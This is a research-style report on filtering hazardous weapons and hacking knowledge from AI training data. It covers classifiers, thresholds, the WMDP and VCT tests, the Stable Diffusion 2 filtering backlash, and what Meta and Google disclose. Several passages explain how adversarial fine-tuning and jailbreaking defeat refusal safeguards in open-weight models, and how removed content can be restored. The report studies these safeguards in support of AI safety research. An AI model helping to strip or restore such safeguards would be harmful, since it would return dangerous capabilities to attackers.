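# Hazardous-knowledge filtering in released AI models, 2023–2026: adoption and measured effects

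## What is filtered, at which stage, and how the effect is measured

Hazardous-knowledge filtering removes text about weapons, hacking or other dangerous subjects from an AI model's training data. The aim is a model that cannot help with these subjects, rather than one that has the knowledge but declines to share it. Unlearning has the same aim but is applied after training. The developer changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so that it loses the chosen knowledge or appears to. Most of the concern is about cyberattacks and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, and most of the open experiments use biology or medicine.

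Most of the text that filters target does not give direct instructions for causing harm. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) sort knowledge into bands, from harmless general biology and computer security to explicit instructions for making smallpox. The middle band includes expert virology, reverse genetics (methods for reconstructing viruses) and the groundwork for finding software vulnerabilities. They expect that removing this band would take away much of what someone would need to reach the dangerous one. But vaccine researchers and network defenders also need this dual-use knowledge, so filtering it makes a model less useful to them.

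### How a model acquires knowledge

A language model begins with random weights. In pretraining, it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more likely. The model tends to retain whatever improves its predictions, from French grammar to the replication cycle of influenza, without anyone choosing which facts it learns.

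Mid-training, which some researchers call annealing, continues pretraining on a smaller, more carefully selected corpus. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used 500 billion tokens of web text for pretraining and 50 billion tokens for mid-training. Half of the mid-training data was more web text, and the rest was mainly academic papers, encyclopedia articles and instruction-style exercises. Leaving this stage unfiltered would expose the model to a concentrated source of the science that filtering is meant to remove.

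Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations and ratings of its answers, and developers teach refusals at this stage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes pretraining as supplying capabilities more or less indiscriminately and post-training as drawing them out in a form people can use. Filtering therefore changes the data before pretraining or mid-training, while unlearning changes the weights afterwards. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also screen what users type and what the model returns.

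### Why refusals do not protect a downloadable model

Refusal training changes how a model uses its knowledge but does not remove that knowledge. This may be tolerable when a company runs the model on its own servers, because it can monitor for abuse, close accounts and patch the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer has none of these controls over the downloaded copies and cannot recall them.

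The usual attack is adversarial fine-tuning, meaning further training to restore or add what the developer tried to withhold. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to harden models against it and found that the safeguards consistently failed within several hundred training steps, often fewer. Ordinary fine-tuning on innocuous text can also undo such safeguards, so a firm that adapts a model to its own documents may remove the protection by accident.

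EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the research group that led the same experiment, concludes that even a fully jailbroken model, one whose refusals have been defeated, is unlikely to help if it lacks knowledge of the subject. A year earlier, Li and colleagues were less impressed with filtering because users could add the missing knowledge through fine-tuning. Both points hold, but restoring missing knowledge requires the hazardous material itself and someone able to identify it, while removing refusals takes little data and no expertise in weapons.

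### A filter, step by step

The developer starts with labelled examples of documents that experts regard as hazardous and a larger set of ordinary documents, including some from neighbouring fields. The developer extracts a list of keywords from the hazardous documents, then uses software to search the whole corpus for them. This search takes little enough computation to run on hundreds of millions of documents. The *Deep Ignorance* experiment used a list of about 6,000 terms and flagged documents containing at least two of them for further review. More than nine in ten documents passed without further review.

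Keyword matching is imprecise because a word like "virus" can refer to a pathogen or to malware, depending on context. Documents that match therefore go to a classifier, a small language model trained on the labelled examples, which scores each one between 0 and 1 for how hazardous it looks. The classifier can score long documents in chunks, and one hazardous chunk is enough to filter out the whole document.

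Developers then choose a threshold, the score above which text is removed, and this choice matters as much as the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline removed about 2% of mid-training documents at a threshold of 0.5 and about 5% at roughly 0.01, using the same classifier.

The last step is to remove or mask the flagged text. The simplest option is to drop the whole document. Rathi and Radford instead acted only on the flagged tokens, either replacing them with a placeholder or leaving them in the text without training the model to predict them (loss masking). Loss masking keeps the surrounding sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something about the flagged material. Dropping whole documents shrinks the corpus and reduces the share of science in it. A developer can replace the dropped documents with others that matched the keywords but that the classifier cleared.

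### Precision and recall

Take an invented corpus of 1,000 documents. Forty are hazardous, 160 are ordinary biology and medicine, and 800 are about everything else. Precision is the share of removed documents that really were hazardous. Recall is the share of the hazardous documents that the filter removed. One classifier at three thresholds might do this:

| Threshold | Removed | Hazardous text caught | Hazardous text missed | Useful text lost | Precision | Recall |
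|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 91% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 34 | 6 | 14 | 71% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 90 | 39 | 1 | 51 | 43% | 98% |

Moving from the middle row to the bottom one removes five more hazardous documents and 37 more useful ones. The corpus as a whole then loses only 9% of its documents. But if the 51 useful documents lost all come from biology and medicine, as they probably would, almost a third of the documents in those fields are gone.

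Real classifiers also tend to lose precision as they catch more of the target text. For *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) built a classifier for medical text, a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. At a strict threshold, its precision was 94%, but it found only 51% of the medical documents. The setting that best balanced precision and recall still left 15% of them in the corpus. For their filter, the researchers chose a setting that caught 99% at 45% precision and removed a fifth of all tokens. The *Deep Ignorance* keyword list alone reached 98% recall at 44% precision.

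Precision measured on one corpus does not transfer well to another, because it depends on how rare hazardous text is. If the invented corpus were ten times larger but still had only 40 hazardous documents, the lowest threshold would still catch 39 of them, but it would also remove about 510 useful documents, and precision would fall to 7%. The 44% figure above comes from a test set rich in hazardous papers and in web pages that the list had already flagged, so it is a poor guide to the web at large.

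The evidence so far suggests that missing hazardous text is a worse error than removing harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a small model on simple stories in English and Spanish while trying to keep it from learning Spanish. The benefit of filtering dropped quickly when even a few Spanish stories got through. A language may be easier to learn from a few examples than virology is, so the result may not fully apply to hazardous knowledge. But Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern when they deliberately corrupted the labels of a medical filter, with the first few errors doing the most damage. They also found that a partial remedy is to lower the threshold until even a mediocre classifier misses very little, and rely on a large enough model to learn everything else from the remaining text, though this somewhat reduced performance across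 the board.

Better labels would help, but Shilov and colleagues point out that they are expensive at this scale and that unwanted content often sits inside otherwise benign documents. Even with more labelling, this kind of classifier sorts passages by topic, while developers care about what the passages enable. It may therefore remove text on pathogens that is of no use to an attacker and keep text that could help one without mentioning pathogens.

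### The tests

The standard test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues describe 4,157 questions, but *Exploration Hacking* (2026), which uses the benchmark, gives 3,668 for the public release, so two WMDP scores may not be based on the same questions. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge, closely related topics and components of it, but not the dangerous knowledge itself. To check whether they work as a proxy, Li and colleagues set aside 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

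A low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks knowledge it would need to assist an attack. A high score is much weaker evidence that it could assist one, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. The biology part is also flawed because many of its questions can be answered from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and that three language models shown only the options all got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right. They dropped those questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set. They also made a cloze version, which hides the options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

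The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers more practical laboratory knowledge, with expert-written questions about methods and troubleshooting experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Of its 279 questions, 172 need images, so a text-only model is tested on only the other 107.

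To check whether a filter has removed useful knowledge, researchers use general benchmarks, mainly MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from law to physics. An average across these subjects can hide losses in a few of them. When Li and colleagues applied their own unlearning method, scores fell sharply on introductory virology and computer security but not on college biology. For their biology filter, O'Brien and colleagues reported high-school and college biology separately from the 53 non-biological subjects. They left virology and medical genetics out of both scores because those subjects overlap with WMDP. This makes sense if the goal is to isolate unrelated knowledge, but it leaves the loss of legitimate virology knowledge largely unmeasured.

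Small experimental models often score no better than chance on any of these exams, so studies of them report loss instead, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A higher loss on medical papers means less medical knowledge.

### The unfiltered twin and the above-chance reduction

A low WMDP score alone does not show that a filter worked, because the model may be small or its corpus may have contained little biology before filtering. Developers can isolate the filter's effect by training a second model on unfiltered data, with the same architecture, settings and number of training tokens, so that only the data differs. EleutherAI bases its causal claims on this comparison. The drawback is that the second model costs about as much to train as the first.

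With a twin in hand, the effect can go into one number, the above-chance reduction:

r = (unfiltered score − filtered score) / (unfiltered score − chance)

On a four-option test, guessing scores 25% on average. If the twin scores 65% and the filtered model 45%, then r = 20/40 = 0.5, so the filter has removed half of the twin's advantage over guessing. If the twin scores 45% and the filtered model 25%, the drop is still 20 points, but r = 1 because the filtered model has no measurable advantage over guessing.

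The value of r is unstable when the twin barely beats chance. A fall from 30% to 28% yields r = 0.4, yet two points is close to the sampling error on a test of a thousand questions. Shortcuts also distort r. If the twin scores 60% on a test where picking the longest answer earns 46%, a filtered model that knows nothing but uses that shortcut would show r = 0.4. The test format matters a great deal too. For the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance*, the published scores work out to r = 0.42 on the robust multiple-choice set and 1.05 on the cloze version, where the same model landed slightly below chance.

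### Three questions for any filtered model

Measuring the effect of filtering involves three questions: whether the model knows less, whether someone can restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, and whether someone can supply it in context, through the prompt or a search tool. Success on one does not guarantee success on the others.

Comparing a filtered model with its unfiltered twin shows whether filtering reduced its knowledge. Tamper resistance is the number of fine-tuning steps, tokens or units of compute the filtered model needs to catch up with its twin. Researchers choose what counts as catching up. Glarou and Jaggi stop counting when the filtered model predicts medical papers as well as the unfiltered one, but at that point their models were still worse at answering medical questions. The result also holds only for the attacks tested, and a cleverer attacker may need less. Tokens of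 relevant text are probably the most informative unit, since O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands, and they expect good data to be the scarcer resource.

The same researchers tested whether filtered models could use knowledge supplied in context. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and posed them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Anyone with a search tool could read the paper without the model's help, which limits what the model adds. But Rathi and Radford suggest that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from just a few examples supplied in context.

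### Claims and measurements

A developer's statement in model documentation that it filtered training data for CBRN content may well be true, but it doesn't show what counted as hazardous, how much text was removed, or whether filtering reduced the model's hazardous knowledge. Publishing the classifier's precision and recall provides more evidence, but those figures measure the filter's accuracy, not its effect on the trained model. Measuring that effect requires comparing the filtered model's scores with those of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, or with a suitable substitute. Showing that the effect is durable also requires fine-tuning results.

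By 2025 several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of them gave precise details of what they had filtered, how much they had filtered, what methods they had used, or how they had judged the result.

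## Stable Diffusion 2: filtered images, user backlash and retreat

An early commercial test of strict filtering involved sexual images rather than weapons. In November 2022 the London company Stability AI released version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, after removing adult content from the training data. The model was open-weight, so the company could not rely on monitoring its use. Users complained that the model drew people badly and no longer imitated their favourite artists. About two weeks later the company released version 2.1 with a much looser filter.

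### What the filter removed

Stable Diffusion learns from pictures paired with captions. It generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. A text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into numbers, steers the process. The training pictures came from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned web images assembled by the non-profit group LAION. The group deliberately kept most offensive images and gave each image a safety score so that developers could decide what to exclude. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) report in *LAION-5B* that their classifier flagged 3% of the images as NSFW ("not safe for work").

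An early version of the classifier was built using about 682,000 images in five categories: "neutral", "drawing", "porn", "hentai" and "sexy". The last three counted as unsafe. In testing, this version caught 96% of the unsafe images and wrongly rejected 8% of the safe ones. The 8% rate can't hold for the whole dataset, since the final classifier flagged only 3% of all images. But the test shows that errors on harmless images were a known problem before Stability AI used the classifier.

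The final classifier scores each image from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). According to *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), LAION recommended a threshold of 0.5 and reported 96.1% accuracy on 3,000 hand-labelled images. Stability AI chose 0.1, which its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* calls "conservative", so the filter could remove images that the classifier rated as much more likely safe than unsafe. Because the unsafe examples included pictures that were merely "sexy", the filter probably removed a good deal of swimwear, dance and fashion photography. The model card does not give the number of images removed.

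Birhane and colleagues object to judging such filters by accuracy alone, because accuracy does not show what kind of content a given threshold removes. They want dataset builders to publish the raw scores and evaluate several thresholds, so that someone training a model to illustrate children's stories could filter more heavily than someone making stock photos. They also found that some inoffensive pictures had captions describing sexual violence against women, a problem no threshold could fix because the classifier scores only the image.

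Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the filter was meant to protect children. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes him as writing on Discord, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." An image model can combine subjects it learned separately, so one that can draw both children and pornography might produce images of child abuse even if its training data contained none. The company therefore had to remove one or the other, and it removed the pornography.

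### Filter or encoder?

The reaction was hostile. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* reports that "a step back" and "a regression" were among the milder comments on the model's main Reddit forum. Some users accused the company of censorship. Others found that prompts they had refined on earlier versions now gave poor results, and that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a fantasy artist whose name had become standard in prompts, no longer worked as intended.

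Much of this had nothing to do with the filter. Version 2.0 also replaced the text encoder, CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on undisclosed data, with OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on public data. Mostaque said that OpenAI's data had "loads of celebrities and artists" and LAION's did not, so the new encoder had fewer chances to connect a name with a style or a face. The Algorithmic Bridge instead says that Stability AI deleted the names of modern artists from the image labels. Mostaque denied restricting artists deliberately, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes a new encoder and an adult-content filter but does not mention editing captions. Stability AI may still have changed encoders partly to avoid lawsuits, which Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, considers a reasonable assumption.

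Version 2.1 helps to separate the two causes, because it kept the new encoder and loosened the filter. O'Connor (2022), in *Stable Diffusion 1 vs 2*, gave the same prompts and settings to versions 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1:

| | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | CLIP | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP |
| Adult-content threshold | None | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Robert Downey Jr. | Recognisable | Poor likeness | Recognisable |
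| Greg Rutkowski's style | Strong | Mostly lost | Still weaker than in 1.5 |

The artist's style did not return when the filter was loosened, which is what one would expect if the encoder was responsible. The actor's face did return, so the filter probably contributed to the loss of celebrities by removing so many pictures of people, although Mostaque attributed that loss to the encoder. O'Connor's comparison is informal, with only a handful of images per prompt, and version 2.1 also had more training than 2.0.

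Some of the decline seems to have come from the change of encoder rather than from missing artists or people. Users had learned to write prompts for the old encoder and now had to learn the new one. When O'Connor asked for an "infinity pool", version 2.0 did worse than 1.5, and one of its three images was almost incoherent. The pornography filter is unlikely to have caused this. Adding a negative prompt, a list of things the image should not contain, improved the results a great deal, though they still did not match those of 1.5.

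### From 0.1 to 0.98

In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI wrote that its data had improved buildings, interiors and landscapes, but acknowledged that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". The company said it had listened to users and made the filter less aggressive to reduce false positives.

The new threshold was 0.98, so the filter removed an image only if the classifier rated it almost certainly pornographic. LAION recommended 0.5, which means Stability AI had moved in a single step from a setting stricter than recommended to one far looser. It published no results for the values in between. A threshold of 0.5 might have restored most of the ordinary pictures of people while excluding more of the explicit ones.

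The company made version 2.1 by continuing to train the 2.0 models. A copy of the 2.1 model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, shows that the company trained the smaller model for another 220,000 steps on data filtered at 0.98. This added about 16% to the original 1.4 million steps. The company trained the larger model for 55,000 more steps at the old threshold and then 155,000 at the new one.

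The number of users who stayed with version 1.5 is harder to establish. When 2.0 came out, The Algorithmic Bridge predicted that applications built on the earlier versions would not switch, but this was only a forecast. Researchers certainly kept using the first generation. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) still starts from version 1.4 to test ways to suppress nudity. Such research needs a model that readily produces nudity, and it needs results that can be compared with earlier papers, so the choice of 1.4 shows little about what artists or businesses prefer. Even a reliable count of people still using 1.5 would not measure opposition to filtering, because many may have stayed for the artists' styles that the new encoder had lost.

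### How much nudity remained

The strict filter had a modest measured effect. Researchers commonly test image models on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and check the results with automatic detectors. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) found that the probability of an inappropriate image on the sexual prompts was 0.35 for version 1.4 and 0.29 for version 2.0, a reduction of about a sixth. Across all the prompts, which also cover subjects that Stability AI had not filtered for, such as violence, the figures were 0.39 and 0.40.

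The available figures for version 2.1 count exposed body parts. In *Selective Amnesia* (2023), detections of female breasts fell by nearly half, from 295 with version 1.4 to 154 with version 2.1, and detections of all body parts fell from 809 to 555. The total is a poor measure of pornography because it includes armpits and feet. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports 376 detections for version 1.4 and 197 for 2.1, again a drop of nearly half. SafeDiffusion-R1 counts 646 for version 1.4 on the same prompts. Totals depend heavily on how researchers set up the detector, so comparisons between papers mean little.

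None of these comparisons tests a filtered model against an otherwise identical unfiltered one. Versions 1.4 and 2.0 also differ in their encoders and training, so part of the drop may come from an encoder that interprets the prompts differently. The results also do not show whether the 0.1 threshold suppressed nudity better than the 0.98 threshold, since none of these papers reports figures for both version 2.0 and version 2.1.

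*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) found that version 2.0 could still generate nudity despite the filter, and described retraining on filtered data as very expensive. A cheaper method, presented in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, did better on the same test. It steered version 1.4 away from inappropriate content while generating each image, which cut the figure for sexual prompts from 0.35 to 0.06 without retraining. But this steering is extra code that runs alongside the model, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out, whereas filtering at least forces a user who wants the missing content to do some training.

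### Putting the content back

The Decoder reports that Mostaque told critics they could get around the filter by fine-tuning the model on NSFW images themselves. He compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base to which the community could add its own toppings. He thought it was hard to remove something from a trained model and much easier to add it.

Users already had tools to fine-tune the model themselves. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method popular with hobbyists, teaches a model a new subject or style from a small set of pictures. Broader changes need more images and computing, and a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money on Kickstarter for models without restrictions. The best-documented restoration is Stability AI's own version 2.1, which is version 2.0 fine-tuned on images that the first filter had excluded. Version 2.1 showed that further training could repair the damage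 to pictures of people, but Stability AI had a large computing cluster, so this example is a poor guide to what the same repair would cost a hobbyist.

Sexual images are also plentiful and anyone can recognise them, unlike the material needed to restore weapons knowledge.

### Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5

The argument resumed in June 2024, when Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Users posted generated images of people with fused limbs and twisted torsos, often from prompts as simple as a woman lying on grass. Many blamed the removal of nude images from the training data, reasoning that a model needs them to learn anatomy.

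The theory is plausible, given what had happened with version 2.0, and the company confirmed in its research paper on version 3 that it had filtered out sexual content before training. But the evidence is much weaker than in 2022, when Stability AI published its thresholds, admitted that the filter had removed too many images of people, and released a second version with a looser filter. For version 3 it published no threshold, and outsiders had no otherwise similar model with a looser filter to compare it with. Version 3 also had a new architecture and a new combination of text encoders, either of which could have affected how it drew bodies.

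Users had also been trying to prevent bad anatomy in models trained without the filter. In 2022, O'Connor tried a negative prompt borrowed from Mostaque on both version 1.5 and version 2.0, and it already listed "poorly drawn hands", "extra arms" and "bad anatomy".

When Stability AI released version 3.5 in October 2024, it acknowledged that version 3 Medium had not fully met the company's standards or users' expectations. The announcement described changes to the architecture and did not attribute the earlier faults to filtering. Version 3.5 therefore can't be used to check the effect of filtering, as version 2.1 could. Filtering may have contributed to the deformed bodies, but nobody has shown how much.

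### Who would pay for a filter

Stability AI still excluded the most explicit images from version 2.1, despite accusations of censorship, and left it to others to add them back. But it soon moved to fix the model's difficulty with drawing ordinary people. The retreat was therefore mainly a response to false positives, the harmless pictures that the filter had removed along with the pornography.

Stability AI was also in an unusually weak position. By O'Connor's account, the company had used more than a million hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 chips to build version 2.0, yet the model had to compete with version 1.5, which was free and which the company could not remove from users' computers.

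The main difference between filtering weapons knowledge and filtering images is who would notice the loss. Almost everyone who uses an image generator wants pictures of people, and a deformed hand is obvious. Few language model users ask about reconstructing viruses, and most would never discover that the model answered such questions badly. The virologists and vaccine researchers who would notice need this knowledge, but they are a small group, so a developer could do them considerable harm without facing a backlash like the one on Reddit. Filtering cybersecurity knowledge would be more like the Stable Diffusion case, because programmers are among the heaviest users of language models and much of the security knowledge they need is dual-use.

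## What Meta, Google, Mistral and Amazon disclose about filtering

Meta, Google, Mistral and Amazon, which all release open-weight language models, disclose much less about their filters than Stability AI did. They mostly describe removing child abuse material, personal data and adult websites. The clearest claim of weapons-related filtering is one sentence Meta published in April 2026 about a model it kept closed.

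### One word for several filters

Developers filter training text for several reasons and tend to describe most of this filtering as "safety". They remove child sexual abuse material because it is illegal to hold, personal data because it creates privacy problems, and pornography and hate speech because they make a model harder to offer to customers. They also remove spam and duplicates, which waste computing power and teach the model little.

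Filters like these remove almost no dual-use science, because most of it is in journals, theses and textbooks. A quality filter may even increase its share of the training data. For Llama 3, Meta trained a classifier to favour pages like those Wikipedia cites, and a paper on reverse genetics would pass it more easily than most web pages. A company can therefore truthfully say that it filtered its data for safety even if the data still includes every virology paper.

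The table separates weapons and hacking knowledge from everything else. "Not stated" means the developer's description doesn't mention the point, and "unclear" means the evidence is inconclusive.

| Release | Removed for law, privacy, decency or general safety | Weapons or hacking knowledge removed | CBRN or cyber tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Sites with much personal information | No | Red-teaming, no scores |
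| Llama 3 (2024) | Sites with personal information, adult content or content Meta ranks as harmful | Not stated | Trials with people: no significant uplift |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | "Data filtering", contents not stated | Not stated | Described, no scores |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | WMDP biology 86.5%, VCT 37.0% |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement | Met Meta's release thresholds |
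| Gemma 1 (February 2024) | Child abuse material, personal data, "unsafe" text | Not stated | Described, no scores |
| Gemma 2 (June 2024) | As Gemma 1 | Not stated | Solved 34 of 76 basic hacking exercises |
| Gemma 3 (March 2025) | As Gemma 1 | Not stated | CBRN knowledge "low" |
| Gemma 4 (April 2026) | As Gemma 1 | Not stated | Meta's tests: WMDP biology 85.9%, VCT 43.5% |
| Mistral 7B (September 2023) | Not stated | Not stated | General refusal test only |
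| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | Unclear; company policy is not to describe training data | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ergo (December 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | None among the launch benchmarks |

The filtering statements behind these entries give no figure for the share of text removed and no comparison with an unfiltered twin.

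### Meta

Meta was unusually open about how little it had filtered the training data for Llama 2, released in July 2023. It said in the accompanying paper that it had excluded sites known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals but had done no further filtering, partly to keep the model useful for detecting hate speech. Meta ran a toxicity classifier over a sample of the English data, which flagged about 0.2% of documents. The base model did no better than its rivals on toxicity tests. Meta speculated that the light filtering might be why, but it had no version of Llama 2 with heavier filtering for comparison. Testers also tried to get the model to help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Meta called the findings marginal and said it had mitigated them.

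The Llama 3 paper, a year later, has the most detail on method. Meta blocked whole domains that were likely to contain personal information or adult content, or that its own safety standards ranked as harmful. It then counted obscene words to catch adult sites that the block lists had missed. Meta did not say whether the harmful domains included any about weapons. Blocking domains is in any case an imprecise way to remove dual-use knowledge, since a scientific publisher keeps vaccine research and hazardous methods on the same domain. Meta measured how often the model repeated its training text word for word, which matters for privacy and copyright, but not whether the filters had reduced hazardous knowledge.

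Meta ran two trials to test whether Llama 3, its 2024 model, could aid misuse. In one, teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with only the internet and others with Llama 3 as well. In the other, 62 volunteers from within Meta attempted hacking challenges with and without the model. Meta found no significant uplift, meaning added ability to cause harm, in either trial. The results are useful evidence about the risk from Llama 3, but they don't show whether the filter reduced that risk, because nobody in the trials used an unfiltered version.

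Meta described its data in less detail for Llama 4, released in April 2025, than it had before, saying only that it had combined data filtering with other data mitigations. The model card describes expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, but it gives no scores.

In April 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced a closed model from its next family and attributed the model's strong refusals on biological and chemical weapons to pretraining data filtering, safety-focused post-training and guardrails around the system. The announcement doesn't separate the filter's effect from that of refusal training, and the refusal scores can't either. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives scores of 98.0% on a test of biological refusals and 99.4% on one for chemical agents, but Meta ran both tests on the deployed system,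 with its other safeguards in place.

The knowledge tests in the same report are more informative, and they give little sign of a filter:

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 88.4% | 88.7% | 90.1% |
| WMDP chemistry | 85.6% | 81.0% | 85.6% |
| WMDP cyber | 89.8% | 90.1% | 90.5% |
| VCT | 49.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |

Despite Meta's filtering, Muse Spark scores very high on WMDP, about the same as its two closed competitors. Most filtering research tries to lower scores on this benchmark. Perhaps Meta filtered only explicit instructions for making weapons, which WMDP deliberately leaves out. The competitors' training data may also have been filtered, in which case this comparison would hide an effect that all three models share. Comparing Muse Spark with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data would show whether filtering reduced the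 proxy knowledge that WMDP tests.

Meta did not treat the filter as sufficient. It concluded that Muse Spark without mitigations probably reached the "high risk" category for chemical and biological threats, because it could not rule out that a public release would contribute materially to an attack. It lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" after adding refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. Cybersecurity was less of a concern because the model was worse than its rivals at hacking, although it did well on questions about the subject. It scored 65.4% on one set of hacking challenges, compared with 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

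Detection and monitoring work only while Meta runs the model. This became important in August 2026, when the company announced a return to open weights. It released a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). It released those weights in October as Muse Spark Open (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026).

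In a short safety section of its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta writes that it gave the model additional safety post-training because open weights bring their own considerations. It also writes that the model met its framework's thresholds for release, and refers readers to the model card for detailed results. The announcement does not mention data filtering. This is a strange omission if Muse Spark 1.2 inherited the filtering that Meta had advertised in April, since filtering is the safeguard most likely to remain effective after users download the weights. Additional post-training offers less protection, and the same announcement points users to tools for training the model further.

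Muse Glimmer has a fuller card, and Unsloth, a company that repackages open models, provides a copy of it in *Muse Glimmer 30B*. Under mitigations during training, Meta lists three methods that shape the model's behaviour: example conversations that show safe behaviour, reinforcement learning that penalises policy violations, and synthetic data that teaches the model to handle private information carefully. The card describes the sources of the training data in one sentence and does not mention removing any of the data.

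Meta justified releasing Muse Glimmer by comparing it with two open-weight models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, and a more capable one, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Muse Glimmer scored 37.0% on VCT, between Qwen's 33.7% and Gemma's 43.5%, while Kimi K3 scored 48.0%. Because people could already download models with as much knowledge or more, Meta judged that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. It ran no separate cyber tests to set the risk rating, which it inferred from Muse Glimmer being weaker than Muse Spark.

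This argument is reasonable for one small model. If an attacker already has Kimi K3, removing virology from Muse Glimmer protects nobody and makes the model somewhat less useful to legitimate users. The argument is harder to accept when every developer uses it, because each model released on these grounds becomes part of the baseline for the next. It also gives no developer a reason to filter first. Attackers can use the most knowledgeable open model, so a developer that filters alone accepts all the drawbacks, while other companies can cancel the benefit by releasing models that contain the same knowledge.

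Between Llama 2 and the Muse models, Meta shifted its disclosure from the training data to the finished model. In 2023 it described what it had left in the data but published almost no results on weapons. By 2026 it was publishing long reports with scores on several biology and chemistry tests, but its launch statements no longer made clear what it had removed from the data.

### Google

Google's statements about filtering have barely changed since it released the first Gemma models in February 2024. The model cards describe "rigorous" filtering of child sexual abuse material at several stages of data preparation. They also describe removing personal information and other sensitive data, in a passage that the model-listing site AlphaNeural reproduces from one of the cards. Google says it used automated techniques to remove "certain" personal information, which leaves unclear what it kept.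 The cards also describe filtering for quality and safety in line with Google's policies.

Any removal of weapons knowledge would have to fall under that last category. Google's content policies for Gemma cover instructions for harmful activities, so the filter may well have caught some explicit instructions for making weapons. Nothing in the description suggests that it also removed expert virology and other dual-use material that could help someone make a weapon. The research papers on the early Gemma models describe the aim as reducing the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances", which concerns the model's output rather than its knowledge.

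Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026. NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, summarises the filtering of its training data as covering child abuse material, sensitive data, quality and safety. The training text came from more than 140 languages, which would make a serious weapons filter harder to build. An English keyword list would miss hazardous papers in most of those languages, and the experts labelling examples would need to read more than English. Google does not say how well its safety filtering worked in any of these languages.

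In the public summary of training data that EU law requires, Google (2026) states that Gemma 4 is not a modification of a previous model. Gemma 4 therefore can't have inherited a filter from an earlier model, and Google had to filter the new corpus separately.

Google says it also filters the examples it uses in post-training. According to the data-labelling company Kili Technology, the Gemma 4 report says that Google removed duplicates and examples containing certain personal information, unsafe or toxic model outputs, or a model misidentifying itself. The Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 papers give nearly the same list. Filtering these examples does not remove what the model learned about biology in pretraining.

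Google has disclosed more about its tests, although the detail varied by release. In the first Gemma model card, it mentioned tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and reported that overall results were within acceptable limits. For Gemma 2, it reported that the 27-billion-parameter model solved 34 of 76 hacking exercises in a basic set, one of 13 in an internal set, and none of 13 in the hardest set. For Gemma 3, it used multiple-choice questions to test knowledge relevant to CBRN risks and concluded that the model's knowledge was low. Google did not attribute this to filtering, and a fairly small model could score modestly without it.

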